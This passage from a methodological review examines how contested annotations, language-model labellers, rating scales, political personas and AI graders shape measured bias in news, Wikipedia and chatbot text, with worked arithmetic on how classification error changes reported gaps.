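Many multilingual datasets can't separate the three explanations. In *POLAR*, Naseem, Geislinger and colleagues (2025) had native speakers label online posts in 22 languages as polarized or not, using guidelines adapted to each culture. The share of polarized posts ranged from 11% in Hausa to 91% in Khmer, and agreement coefficients ranged from 0.10 in German to 0.83 in Khmer. But the posts came from different platforms and were about different events, so the figures don't show that Khmer speakers see more polarization than Hausa speakers or that they write more polarized posts.

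### War articles in 20 languages

Another way to remove differences between annotators is to apply the same set of labels to every language. In *Framing War Across Languages*, Xia and Gomez-Zara (2026) did this for 16,058 Wikipedia articles in 20 languages about battles since 1900. They translated the articles into English and looked up the verbs in an English lexicon of connotation frames. They translated the English articles into Spanish and back so that these would not be the only untranslated ones.

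They then compared how each language edition described its own side and the enemy in the same battle. An edition's own side scored higher than the enemy on agency in English, on power and agency in Japanese and Hebrew, and on power, agency and sentiment in Russian. It scored lower than the enemy on power and agency in Arabic, Ukrainian and Vietnamese.

Some of these gaps reflect what happened in the battles. An army that "captured" a city has more power in the lexicon than one that "lost" it, though both verbs may be accurate. Across the 20 languages, the share of battles that a community's side won correlated at 0.95 with its advantage in power. After the researchers adjusted for victory and defeat, Japanese, Hebrew and Russian articles still gave their own side more power than English articles did.

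The Russian result for sentiment may partly reflect a custom in writing about war. "Award" made up 3% of the verbs in positive Russian descriptions of the country's own side, compared with 0.02% in Japanese ones, because Russian articles often list medals for bravery. These passages present the soldiers favourably, but they may seem far more striking to a reader of the English translation than to a reader used to them.

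When all languages share one lexicon, differences in the scores can't come from different annotators. They should reflect differences in the texts, but translation may add differences or hide them. For example, if a Russian verb is more admiring than its usual English translation, it still gets the English verb's score.

#### Checking the lexicon with native speakers

To check for this, Xia and Gomez-Zara recruited three native speakers each of Arabic, Chinese, Japanese and English. Each group judged 50 examples in its own language. The researchers excluded one Japanese annotator for disagreeing too often with the other two. The table shows how often the annotators' combined label matched the lexicon.

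| | Arabic | Chinese | Japanese | English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 77.6% | 76.0% | 73.9% | 68.0% |
| Agency | 75.5% | 74.0% | 69.0% | 64.0% |
| Attitude to subject | 35.8% | 37.0% | 53.8% | 28.9% |
| Attitude to object | 77.5% | 50.0% | 55.1% | 36.6% |

The match was much worse for sentiment than for power and agency, except for attitude toward the object in Arabic. Xia and Gomez-Zara therefore advise substantial caution about their sentiment results. They suggest the lexicon may miss culture-specific feelings about war.

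Translation may be part of the reason, but it is probably not the main one, because English had the lowest match on every measure even though its annotators read untranslated text. More likely, the sentiment labels are a poor guide to how a writer feels about a particular army because they describe verbs in general. This would also explain why sentiment did worse than power here but better than power in Park and colleagues' comparison of translated verbs.

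The check is also not fully independent, because annotators saw the English translation and the English verb along with the original sentence. A Japanese annotator may have judged the connotation of the English verb, in which case a match with the lexicon doesn't show that the Japanese verb has the same connotation. The check used only 50 examples per language, so finding no significant difference between languages in power or agency is weak evidence that none exists.

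### Shared ratings of words

There is also good evidence that people in different cultures largely agree on which words are positive and which are negative. In *Supervised Semantic Differential for Cross-Cultural Concept Analysis*, Sikora, Lenartowicz and Plisiecki (2026) compared existing ratings of 13,915 English, 4,905 Polish and 1,031 French words. They used a model that places words from all three languages in one space, with similar words close together. For each language, they found the direction in which words become more positive, then measured how closely the directions matched, with a score of 1 meaning identical and 0 meaning unrelated.

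The 95% interval for how closely languages matched on positivity was 0.87 to 0.89 for English and Polish, 0.69 to 0.80 for English and French, and 0.64 to 0.75 for Polish and French. Sikora and colleagues conclude that the distinction between positive and negative is largely shared. For English and Polish, the match was weaker for how exciting a word is (0.79 to 0.82) and weakest for how much control it suggests (0.64 to 0.72). This fits Park and colleagues' finding that labels for power transferred less well than labels for sentiment. The comparisons with French don't clearly show a stronger match for positivity than for excitement, perhaps because there were so few French words. Sikora and colleagues also warn that differences may come from the choice of words or from the texts used to build the model.

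*Human language reveals a universal positivity bias* (2014) compares happiness ratings in ten languages, using words that translate reliably from one to another. The correlations between languages ranged from 0.73 to 0.89. The largest differences arose when a word's main meaning changed in translation, as with "lying" and the Spanish *acostado*, which means lying down.

The psychologist Charles Osgood led the best-known work on this question in the mid-20th century. Teenage boys around the world rated how good, powerful and active various concepts are, on scales from −3 to +3. In *Cultural variations in sentiments*, Heise (2014) reanalysed the surviving ratings of 620 concepts in 17 cultures. The typical distance between two cultures' ratings, across all three scales, was about 1.1 or 1.2. That is slightly more than the step from "slightly good" to "quite good", but less than the distance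 between imaginary cultures with randomly assigned ratings.

These results make it unlikely that connotations differ completely between languages. They are weaker evidence of agreement on the contested topics and mild wording that bias studies often examine. Words with strong connotations, such as "murder" and "mother", can produce a high correlation even if people disagree about many words near the middle of the scale. A one-point difference can also move a word from "slightly good" to neutral, which changes its label.

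Some of Osgood's concepts did divide cultures sharply. The largest distance was 5.0, between Germany and Malaysia on "wine". Seven of the 17 cultures have no rating for "homosexual", and Heise explains that when researchers left out a concept, it was usually because it was too inflammatory to ask about. The data may therefore understate disagreement on the kind of topic that Park and colleagues studied. The ratings are also about 60 years old and come only from boys, so they are a poor guide to what people in any of these cultures think now.

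### Variation within one country

Heise also found that nationality is a poor predictor of differences in ratings. The overall distance between the ratings of White and Black Americans was 33.6, slightly more than the 32.8 between those of White Americans and Germans. A label from "American annotators" can therefore depend on which Americans took part.

Even a small group of similar people can disagree widely about labels. *Challenges in Annotating Datasets to Quantify Bias in Under-represented Society* (Yogarajan, Dobbie and colleagues, 2023) adapted Sheng and colleagues' regard method to New Zealand, using prompts such as "The Māori person worked as" and "The Pakeha person was described as" (Pākehā are non-Māori New Zealanders, usually of European descent). Three annotators labelled 285 GPT-2 completions as positive, negative, neutral or unclear. All three were men aged 20 to 40 with at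 least a master's-level qualification, and one was Māori. They all chose the same label for only 96 completions, or 34%.

In one text, a Pākehā person was "very nice" and the family had been in contact with the police since "the incident". The annotators had to guess whether the family were suspects, witnesses or victims. They also had to decide whether a job as a janitor should count as negative. Sheng and colleagues had settled such questions with examples, but the New Zealand annotators had only a definition and two examples about character. The researchers worried that ranking jobs would reinforce prejudice against people with low incomes.

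Local knowledge sometimes helped the annotators agree. All three labeled a sentence about a Māori person who earned money by selling land to white people as negative. The loss of Māori land is a painful part of New Zealand's history, and an annotator who doesn't know this could easily read the sentence as neutral.

Unlike Sheng and colleagues, Yogarajan and colleagues left the group names visible, so the annotators' attitudes to Māori and Pākehā people may have affected their labels. But the paper doesn't report whether the Māori annotator disagreed with the other two more than they disagreed with each other. Even if he did, researchers couldn't tell from one person's labels whether the reason was his culture or his personal judgement. To find out, they would need several annotators from each community. They could then check, as Lee and colleagues did for countries, whether the communities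 differ more than randomly mixed groups do.

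## What classifiers and language models learn from contested labels

If annotators' labels reflect one group's reading of contested sentences, a model trained on those labels can apply that reading to thousands of texts no annotator has seen.

### From a divided panel to a single answer

Suppose a classifier's training data contain 1,000 sentences in which an official "refused to back down", and 60% of the annotator pool would call such a sentence negative and 40% neutral. If five annotators judge each sentence and the researchers keep the majority label, about 680 sentences will be labeled negative and 320 neutral.

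If nothing in the wording separates the 680 from the 320, training will push the classifier towards labelling all 1,000 negative, because that matches the most labels. A 60–40 split among annotators then becomes 68–32 after voting and 100–0 after classification. Many classifiers output a probability for each label, which can preserve some of the split, but a study that counts only the most likely label discards that information.

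Researchers test a classifier on sentences kept out of its training, but the same annotators usually label both the training and test sentences. Suppose the annotators and a second group of readers agree on 800 of 1,000 test sentences, while the annotators call the other 200 negative and the second group calls them neutral. A classifier that matches the annotators on 760 of the 800 and 180 of the 200 has an accuracy of 94%. Against the second group's labels, its accuracy would be at most 78%, and the 180 extra errors would all make the texts look more negative. The 94% would be the same however the second group read the sentences, so it is no evidence of how that group reads them.

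A classifier can also learn annotators' attitudes to particular people. If annotators who dislike a minister rate a sentence about the minister opening a bridge slightly lower, the minister's name may be the only difference between that sentence and similar ones with higher ratings. The classifier will then tend to give lower scores to sentences containing the name.

### A Polish emotion model

Plisiecki, Lenartowicz and colleagues (2024), in *High Risk of Political Bias in Black Box Emotion Inference Models*, looked for this effect in a model from their own laboratory. The model scores how positive a Polish text is, from 0 to 100. It learned from 10,000 social media texts, mostly about politics, each rated by five of 20 psychology students. The students' average age was 24, and 80% were women. They were told to rate the emotion they read in each text, not their own reaction to it. The model's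 scores correlated at 0.87 with the students' ratings on test data, which would normally count as a good result.

The researchers then gave the model the names of 24 well-known politicians with no other text. A name on its own is neither positive nor negative, but the scores ranged from 42.3 to 56.6. Politicians from United Right, the right-wing coalition then in government, tended to score lowest. The researchers then removed the 459 texts that mentioned any of these politicians, less than 6% of the training texts, and trained a second model on the rest. The table shows how many points higher each opposition group scored than United Right, after adjusting for the politicians' gender.

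| Opposition group | Position | Original model | Model without the 459 texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third Way | centre-right | 5.73 | 3.70 |
| Civic Coalition | centre | 5.83 | 1.55 |
| New Left | left | 3.03 | 0.76 |
| Confederation | right to far right | 6.15 | 2.69 |

Leaving out the texts reduced the gaps by a third to three quarters. The gaps were then no longer statistically significant at the 5% level, whether the names appeared alone or in neutral or political sentences, although Plisiecki and colleagues think some bias remains.

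These figures are based on only 22 politicians, and the adjustment for gender depends on two women. Without that adjustment, party explained 49% of the variation in the original scores and was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.051).

#### The annotators' politics

Five months after the annotation, the researchers sent the students an anonymous, optional questionnaire with two statements, and 15 of the 20 replied. All 15 agreed that gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish. Five agreed that the government should reduce income differences, five disagreed and five did neither.

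The New Left scored lower than Confederation, the most conservative party, but it should have scored well above it if the students' progressive social views had caused the gaps. Plisiecki and colleagues suggest that the students may have disliked the government more than they favoured any ideology. This explanation fits the scores better, but the questionnaire had no questions about the government.

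The second model shows that the first learned much of the difference from texts about these politicians, but not whether the students or the texts caused it. If posts about the governing coalition were more hostile, impartial annotators would also have rated them low, and the model would still have learned to associate those names with hostility.

Plisiecki and colleagues reject this explanation, partly because the average rating of the texts about a politician explained little of the score for the name. But those averages come from the same students, and half of the politicians appeared in about eight texts or fewer, so the averages are unreliable. The researchers also argue that the bias probably wasn't in the texts because the students agreed only moderately. This argument is weak because a dislike that the students shared would have raised their agreement. A better test would be to have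 coalition supporters rate the same 459 texts.

Whichever explanation is right, the model scores a sentence lower because of whose name is in it, so it is a poor tool for comparing how newspapers treat different parties. Plisiecki and colleagues don't recommend deleting texts as a general remedy, since names are only one of the things that can bias a model's scores. They prefer lists of words that people have rated one at a time, because researchers can inspect and correct the ratings, though they accept that such lists are much less accurate.

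### Language models as annotators

When a researcher prompts a general-purpose language model to label text, the labels depend on the text the model learned from, the developer's later training and the wording of the prompt. Nobody can say exactly whose judgement the labels reflect, so the researcher can't send those people a questionnaire.

One worry is that a language model used to label text will side with the majority group when people disagree. Brown, Atreja and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* on four datasets, two about toxicity, one about offensiveness and one about politeness. All four recorded annotators' gender and education, and three also recorded race. GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash labelled the texts with three prompts each, and the researchers checked whether each label matched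 each human annotator's.

The models did not consistently match one group's labels better than another's. For example, they agreed more with white annotators about offensiveness and politeness, but less in one of the toxicity datasets. Brown and colleagues estimate that a model was at most about 5% more likely to agree with one group than another. How much the annotators disagreed with each other predicted the models' agreement with them far better than demographics did. The researchers conclude that the under-representation of particular groups is not a substantial concern.

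The result about disagreement is partly arithmetic, as the researchers acknowledge. If ten annotators all call a comment toxic, a model can match all ten. If they split five to five, it can match only five, whichever label it gives. Disagreement's strength as a predictor therefore doesn't show that the models treat both sides of a dispute equally.

The small demographic gaps are more reassuring. They address the worry about demographic majorities fairly well, at least for gender, race and education. But the study provides little evidence about reader stance, because it didn't examine annotators' politics, which seem to matter more than demographic categories for labels on political topics. It also measured how toxic or polite a text was, not how it presented a particular person. A model's labels could match men's and women's equally often and still match those of the mayor's opponents whenever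 a reporter writes that she "dodged" a question.

#### The rating scale

A model's label can also change when the researcher changes only the numbers on the scale. In *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, Jo, Kim and Hee (2026) had five recent models score film reviews for sentiment, news sentences for political leaning and online comments for toxicity. They used 16 scales, which varied in the number of points (3, 5, 11 or 21), whether scores had to be whole numbers, and whether the scale included negative numbers. They converted every score to a range from 0 to 1 and divided this range into three equal categories.

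Changing one feature of the scale moved about a fifth of the texts into another category. The share was 8% to 10% for sentiment, 13% to 15% for political leaning and 29% to 40% for toxicity. Toxicity was probably the most sensitive because it has no natural negative side. On a scale from −5 to +5, 0 is the midpoint, but the models seemed to use it for "not toxic".

Connotation can be positive or negative, so the toxicity figures are probably higher than the figures for connotation would be. The sentiment figures may be too low, because film reviewers usually state their opinions more openly than news reporters do. Some of the changes may also be ordinary variation, since a model can give different scores when run twice on the same prompt.

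Jo and colleagues also gave the models detailed scoring criteria, which made almost no difference. This suggests that the instability comes less from vague instructions than from how the models turn a judgement into a number. Bias studies could therefore get different results partly because they use different scales, such as Parry-Jones's five values and the 0-to-100 scale in the study of American television news.

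#### Assigned personas

Researchers can also tell a model to answer as a person with particular politics. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) gave eight open-weight models political personas and had them judge whether the sentiment towards each of 30 topics was positive or negative. Accuracy was 9 to 12 percentage points lower with left-wing, right-wing, authoritarian and libertarian personas than with no persona, and about 3 points lower with centrist ones.

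"Accuracy" here means agreement with the dataset's labels. Even a persona that perfectly imitated a committed partisan would lose accuracy wherever such partisans reject those labels. Without labels from real partisans, it is impossible to tell good imitation from error. The personas also made different mistakes on different topics, so they didn't simply add random errors, though 30 topics are too few to show a clear pattern.

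The choice of persona and its wording each had a modest effect on hate speech predictions, with a standard deviation of at most 0.13 in the predicted probability of hate.

It is also doubtful whether a persona produces the reader the researcher asked for. Debevc and colleagues had the models answer a political questionnaire as someone both authoritarian and left-wing. Without the smallest model, 74% of the economic answers were left-wing, but only 48% of the social answers were authoritarian, which is no better than chance. A researcher who used this persona to represent authoritarian left-wing readers would mostly get ordinary left-wing ones.

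### Wikipedia's neutrality rule

Giving a model written rules doesn't necessarily make it judge as the people who apply those rules do. In *Seeing Like an AI*, Ashkinaze, Guan and colleagues (2026) tested three models on sentences that Wikipedia editors had rewritten to remove bias, the same collection in which "pilfered from" became "based on". The models classified 300 sentences as biased or neutral, half from before a rewrite and half from after. The best combination of model and prompt reached about 64% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing, and including the text of Wikipedia's neutrality policy made no significant difference.

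The models also made opposite mistakes. ChatGPT 3.5 labeled 83% of the sentences biased when given no examples, while Mistral-Medium labeled too many neutral. GPT-4 made both mistakes about equally often. The amount of bias a study reports could therefore depend on which model it uses, as with the ratings of Grokipedia and Wikipedia.

These models are several generations old, and newer ones may match the editors better. But the task is also hard for people. In earlier research that Ashkinaze and colleagues cite, people could identify the word an editor had changed only 37% of the time. An editor's rewrite is also an imperfect ground truth, because the editor may have changed one slanted phrase and left another.

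GPT-4 also rewrote the biased sentences. It removed 79% of the words that editors had removed, but made many other changes. Crowdworkers who didn't know who had written each version rated GPT-4's as more neutral than the editors' 70% of the time. This may be partly because GPT-4 also improved the grammar and style, since 61% found its versions more fluent. But the crowdworkers may also have had a different idea of neutrality from the editors. If so, a model that learned to match the editors perfectly would match the public less well.

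### Company graders of political bias

AI companies also use language models to judge whether their own products are politically biased. For OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), the company wrote about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic had five versions, from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. GPT-5 thinking then scored the answers from 0 to 1 for five faults:

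- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political slant
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side selectively
- refusing to answer without a good reason

Most readers can probably agree on whether an answer is a refusal. Selective coverage is harder to judge, because the grader has to decide where "multiple, legitimate viewpoints exist", and people with different politics often disagree about which viewpoints are legitimate.

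OpenAI checked the grader against reference answers it had created to illustrate its own standard of objectivity. This can show that the grader applies the company's standard. OpenAI describes no check against the judgements of liberals and conservatives, so its estimate that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's real answers show signs of political bias is based on that standard.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) compares pairs of answers. Anthropic gave models 1,350 pairs of requests from opposing sides, such as one for an essay in favour of a policy and one for an essay against it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether the first response was better, the second was better, or both were similarly helpful. A pair counted as even-handed if the grader gave "similarly helpful" a probability above 50%. Separate questions covered refusals and how far each response acknowledged opposing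 views.

By this measure, Gemini 2.5 Pro was even-handed in 97% of pairs, Grok 4 in 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 in 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 94%, GPT-5 in 89% and Llama 4 in 66%. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (April 2026) reports scores of 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6. *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), from the automated news site The Stochastic Parrot, reports that Anthropic's next generation reached 99% in October. The site also ran 36 pairs of its own with a grader from outside Anthropic, which found two of the new Claude models even-handed on 34 to 36 of them, but 36 pairs are too few to distinguish a rate of 99% from one of 95%.

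Comparing two responses is a good way to catch obvious differences, such as three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other. But Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation* also requires the grader to consider how persuasive the arguments are, including their "emotional resonance". Supporters and opponents of gun control may disagree about which of two equally long essays is more moving.

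### Agreement between graders

Anthropic had other models grade a sample of the same pairs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with GPT-5 on 92% of them and with Claude Opus 4.1 on 94%. In a similar evaluation, human graders agreed only 85% of the time. Anthropic concludes that models are substantially more consistent than people, but it doesn't report the human graders' politics or compare the models' answers with those of graders from each political side.

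The kappas are less impressive, at 0.55 for GPT-5 and 0.76 for Opus 4.1. A kappa of 0.55 with 92% agreement implies that the two models would have agreed about 82% of the time by chance, because both called most pairs even-handed. Anthropic acknowledges this imbalance and considers the comparison with human agreement more informative. However, it reports no kappa for the human graders, who may also have judged a different mix of pairs.

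GPT-5 and Claude had the same instructions but disagreed, partly over what counts as even-handed. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair of responses when one was neutral but avoided the request, or when one side got a noticeably better argument. Claude marked such pairs as uneven. Their results differed most for Llama 4, the model with the lowest score.

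Even perfect agreement among these graders would show only that the result doesn't depend on which one a researcher uses. Models from different companies are trained on much of the same public text, so they can share a reading that many people reject. A vote among them can't correct mistakes they all make. If three models each match a town's majority reading on 80% of sentences and make the same mistakes on the rest, they will always agree with one another, but their vote will still match the town's majority on only 80%.

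Repeating a prompt has the same limitation. If a model labels "dodged" negative in all of a hundred runs, but 55% of the town calls the sentence neutral, the model's label is consistent but wrong for the town every time. Repetition can reveal random errors, and comparing models can reveal one model's peculiarities, but neither can reveal a consistent mistake that the models share.

Having a person check a model's labels helps only to the extent that the person represents the relevant readers. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, used GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to rate the political skew of chatbots' answers and to score each other. The writer then reviewed a random subset by hand. This review could catch answers that the models had misread, but it couldn't show whether other readers would agree with a view of balance that the writer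 and the models shared.

The American survey of slant in language model answers comes closer to a test of validity, because Democrats and Republicans rated the answers themselves. The Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that Republicans saw a stronger slant than Democrats did. An automatic grader that gives each answer a single slant score can't match both groups' ratings, even if many other models agree with it.

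## How contested labels change a measured bias

Every classifier makes mistakes, and researchers often hope that these cancel out over thousands of sentences. Whether they do depends largely on how evenly the mistakes are spread across the groups being compared. This is easiest to see when everyone agrees on the correct label.

### When error is equal

A classifier's sensitivity is the share of negative sentences that it labels negative. Its specificity is the share of all other sentences that it correctly keeps out of the negative category. Together they determine what a study will observe:

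observed negative share = sensitivity × true negative share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true negative share)

The observed share of negative sentences includes the negative sentences that the classifier finds and the other sentences that it wrongly labels negative. Suppose 30% of the sentences about party A and 10% of those about party B are negative, and the classifier has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95 for both. The observed share is then 27.5% for party A (24% plus 3.5%) and 12.5% for party B (8% plus 4.5%). The measured gap is 15 percentage points, although the true gap is 20.

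Subtracting one party's formula from the other's gives a simple rule:

observed gap = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true gap

The multiplier is 0.75 in the example and between 0 and 1 for any classifier that does better than guessing. Equal error therefore makes a gap look smaller, but on average it can't reverse the gap or create one.

A classifier can also get the total right while mislabelling many sentences. In *Two Wrongs, No Right*, Kotte (2026) had three small open-weight language models label tweets. One of them, Zephyr, missed 31.6% of the hateful tweets and wrongly flagged 23.9% of the others. The two kinds of error cancelled out, so in a sample where 43.0% of tweets were hateful, it labelled 43.0% as hateful. With the same error rates, a second sample with 23% hateful tweets would appear to have 34%, and the 20-point gap between the samples would look like 9 points.

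The other two models overcounted hate speech, with estimates of 75.2% and 70.6% for the same sample. On tweets about abortion, all three overused the neutral label. According to the dataset's labels, 67.5% of those tweets opposed abortion, but the models' estimates were 27.9%, 43.9% and 43.9%. The best current models are much stronger and probably make fewer mistakes, but the same arithmetic applies to any classifier.

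### When error differs between groups

Error is differential when its frequency or direction differs between groups. Suppose 10% of the sentences about each of two groups are negative, and a classifier has a sensitivity of 0.80 for both. Its specificity is 0.98 for group A but 0.93 for group B, perhaps because articles about group B contain more sarcasm. The observed negative shares are then 9.8% and 14.3%, a gap of 4.5 points when the true gap is zero.

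If the groups are the same size, the classifier's overall accuracy is 94%, which most researchers would consider good. A larger collection makes the problem worse, because the false gap stays the same while its margin of error shrinks.

*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) distinguishes random error, which varies unpredictably, from systematic error, which pushes labels in a consistent direction. But systematic error does not change a bias score if it affects both groups equally. If a model scores every sentence 0.1 too low, both groups' averages fall by 0.1 and the difference between them stays the same.

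TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan (2023), in *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression*, give a real example of differential error. They ran Perspective, a widely used toxicity classifier, on 448,000 human-labelled comments from news sites. It was 92% accurate, but it was more likely to wrongly label a comment as toxic if the comment disclosed the writer's race or ethnicity. In a regression that accounted for this disclosure, comments with more likes were slightly less toxic according to Perspective's labels, but there was no detectable relationship between likes and toxicity when the human labels were used.

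TeBlunthuis and colleagues point out that even random labelling errors can exaggerate an effect in more complicated regressions. Many researchers believe that labelling errors can only hide real effects, but this holds for random errors in the simplest regressions. They also reviewed 48 studies that used trained classifiers. Of these, 85% reported a measure of the classifier's performance, 19% acknowledged that its mistakes might affect the results, and one study corrected for them.

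#### Accuracy and the final result

Labels from a more accurate labeller can still lead to a less accurate result. *Benchmark Illusion* (Yang and Wang, 2026) simulated 10,000 patients, some of whom took a new drug, and three labellers who marked which medical records mentioned a side effect. The drug's true effect, measured as a regression coefficient, was 1.0.

| Labeller's mistakes | Accuracy | Estimated effect |
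|---|---|---|
| Random | 85.0% | 0.62 |
| Misses more side effects among patients on the new drug | 93.6% | 0.37 |
| Misses more side effects among other patients | 93.8% | 1.43 |

The labeller with random errors was the least accurate, but its labels gave the estimate closest to the true effect. The other two were almost equally accurate, yet one made the drug look much safer than it was and the other made it look more dangerous.

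Yang and Wang also repeated an earlier study of economic news on Russian state television. Using crowdworkers' labels, that study had found that the broadcaster linked Russian officials to good economic news more often than to bad, with a difference in probability of about 0.24. When eight language models relabelled the same news, some models' labels led to the same result, but those from Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-2.5-72B led to the opposite one. Gemma's labels differed on half of the news items from those of gpt-oss-120B, which supported the original finding.

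It is unclear how much of this is error. Whether a report credits officials with good news is often a matter of interpretation, and the crowdworkers' labels are one of several interpretations. The reversal shows that the finding depends on who labels the news, but it does not show which labels are right.

*Large Language Model Hacking* suggests that such problems are common. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) used 18 language models to redo 37 labelling tasks from published research, then tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos express more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. Labels from the best models led to a wrong conclusion for about 31% of hypotheses, and labels from the smallest for about half. These errors hid real differences more often than they produced false ones, and conclusions were least reliable when a result was close to the threshold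 for statistical significance.

A conclusion counts as wrong here if it differs from the one based on human labels, so some of the 31% may reflect legitimate differences of judgement. But Baumann and colleagues found no correlation between how much human annotators agreed on a task and how often the models led to wrong conclusions. This is some evidence that contested labels don't always make a study unreliable, which makes sense if the distribution of the mistakes matters more than their number.

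### A perfect classifier and divided readers

Even if a classifier always gives the label its annotators would give, the bias score can depend on who the annotators are.

Suppose a dataset has 100 sentences about group A and 100 about group B. Everyone agrees that 30 of the group A sentences are positive, 10 are negative and 40 are neutral. Readers disagree about the other 20, which report that a member of the group took part in a protest, as in "She led a march against the new law". Group B has 40 positive, 10 negative and 50 neutral sentences, and none about protests. The table shows the result for three kinds of reader.

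| Protest sentences read as | Average for group A | Average for group B | Bias score (A minus B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive | +0.40 | +0.30 | +0.10 |
| neutral | +0.20 | +0.30 | −0.10 |
| negative | 0.00 | +0.30 | −0.30 |

Readers who admire the protesters will score the texts as favouring group A, readers who see the sentences as plain information will score them as favouring group B, and readers who dislike protests will score them as strongly favouring group B. None of these readers has misread a sentence, and a collection a hundred times larger would give the same three scores.

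How researchers combine the labels can also change the measured bias. If 60% of readers see the protest sentences as positive, 30% as neutral and 10% as negative, a majority vote labels them all positive, which gives a bias score of +0.10. Averaging the labels gives each sentence +0.5, for a bias score of zero.

Contested sentences do less damage when both groups have them. If readers change their label for this kind of sentence, the bias score changes by:

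change in label × (contested share in group A − contested share in group B)

With 20 protest sentences in each group, the second factor is zero, and the score is the same for all three kinds of reader. The score is therefore most likely to depend on the reader when one group's texts contain far more of a contested subject, such as activism, religion or military service. Bias researchers are often interested in these comparisons.

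Disagreement between readers can also look like differential error. Readers who dislike protests would label 30 of group A's sentences negative. A classifier that treats protests as neutral finds only 10 of them, so its sensitivity against their labels is 33% for group A and 100% for group B. The same classifier makes no errors when measured against its own annotators' labels. Researchers can use human labels to correct a classifier's errors statistically, but this moves the result towards the judgement of whoever supplied those labels.

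### Missing facts in Wikipedia biographies

*Locating Information Gaps and Narrative Inconsistencies Across Languages* (Samir, Park and colleagues, 2024) shows how these problems can arise in careful research. It compares the English, French and Russian Wikipedia biographies of about 2,700 people, drawn from Park and colleagues' earlier collection of LGBT people and matched controls. Park and colleagues had found that the English articles portrayed LGBT people more favourably than the Russian ones did. The later study examines which facts each language includes.

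The InfoGap method first uses GPT-4 to split each article into single facts. Software then finds the most similar facts in the other language's article, and GPT-4 judges whether they convey the same information. Using GPT-4 for every biography would have been expensive, so the researchers ran it on the biographies of about 20 people and trained smaller models on its answers.

The fact matching seems reliable. One co-author checked 80 facts for each pair of languages and another checked half of those, and their agreement had kappas of 0.71 and 0.78. The method's F1 against these human judgements ranged from 0.78 to 0.90. In the typical biography, the English article contained 66% of the facts in the Russian one, but the Russian article contained only 23% of the facts in the English one.

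The connotation labels came from a similar procedure. GPT-4 received a sentence and the two before it, and classified the sentiment the text implied towards the person as positive, neutral or negative. It also had to explain its answer in one sentence, because it greatly overused "neutral" without this requirement. The smaller models were trained on these labels and then labeled the rest of the collection. Each fact took the label of its sentence, so an award and an arrest reported in the same sentence would get the same label.

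#### The main result

The researchers divided each biography's facts into positive, neutral and negative, and calculated the share of each set that also appeared in the other language. They then used a regression to estimate how this share depended on the facts' connotation, whether the person was LGBT, and the combination of the two.

According to the regression, 50.87% of the negative facts in Russian articles about LGBT people also appeared in English, compared with 38.53% of those in articles about other people. Samir and colleagues conclude that Russian articles disproportionately include negative facts about LGBT people.

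About half of this 12-point gap also appears for neutral facts. The regression coefficients imply that roughly 58% of the neutral facts in Russian articles appeared in English when the person was LGBT, compared with 51% when the person was not. The rest of the gap is specific to negative facts, and its 95% interval excludes zero.

The percentages also measure overlap more than what Russian editors choose to include. They give the share of negative facts in Russian articles that also appear in the English ones, so a high figure could mean that English articles cover negative events in LGBT people's lives more fully. A more direct test of the Russian editors' choices is to check which facts in the English articles also appear in the Russian ones. In that test, negative facts were less likely to appear than neutral ones, and the regression showed no clear sign that this pattern was different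 for LGBT people.

#### The check on the labels

To check GPT-4's connotation labels, the researchers selected 90 sentences. For each of the three languages, they took ten that GPT-4 had labelled positive, ten neutral and ten negative. One co-author then labelled the same sentences by hand. The F1 score was 0.77 for English and French and 0.86 for Russian. In every disagreement, either GPT-4 or the co-author had labelled the sentence neutral.

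This is reassuring about gross errors. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) distinguishes adjacent errors, which are mistakes between neighbouring labels, from distant errors, which are between labels further apart and are usually more serious. But adjacent errors can still reverse a result. In the protest example, changing 20 sentences from neutral to positive moved the bias score from −0.10 to +0.10.

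The check is also too small to show how many of the negative labels were wrong. An F1 of 0.86 on 30 Russian sentences corresponds to about four mistakes, and the ten negative labels could include all of them or none. The paper reports scores by language but not separately for LGBT people and controls, so the scores can't show whether the error differed between the two groups.

The regression mostly used labels from the smaller models, which add errors of their own. The Russian model scored 0.79 against GPT-4's labels on test data. If those data had the same mix of labels as the full collection, always answering "neutral" would have scored about 0.66.

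Finally, the check relied on one reader. The researchers measured agreement between two people on matching facts and found it substantial, but they report no agreement figure for connotation, which readers are much more likely to disagree about.

#### How few wrong labels would matter

Small errors could have a large effect in Russian because negative labels were rare. The models labelled only 1.4% of Russian facts as negative, compared with 7.7% of English and 10.2% of French ones. Of every 1,000 Russian facts, they labelled 14 negative and 658 neutral. If the classifier had wrongly called 1% of the neutral facts negative, those errors would account for about 7 of the 14.

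This is a hypothetical test of how sensitive the result is, and the paper gives no evidence that the error was this large. But it is possible to estimate what such an error would do to the 12-point gap, if English articles share the mislabelled facts as often as other neutral ones:

- If half of the negative labels were wrong only for LGBT people, the true gap would be about 6 points, roughly the same as for neutral facts.
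- If half were wrong for both groups, the true gap would be about 18 points.
- If half were wrong only for the controls, it would be about 25 points.

The error could therefore have made the difference look larger or smaller than it was. To find out which, researchers would need to check a few hundred of the Russian facts labelled negative, separately for each group.

#### Stance and culture

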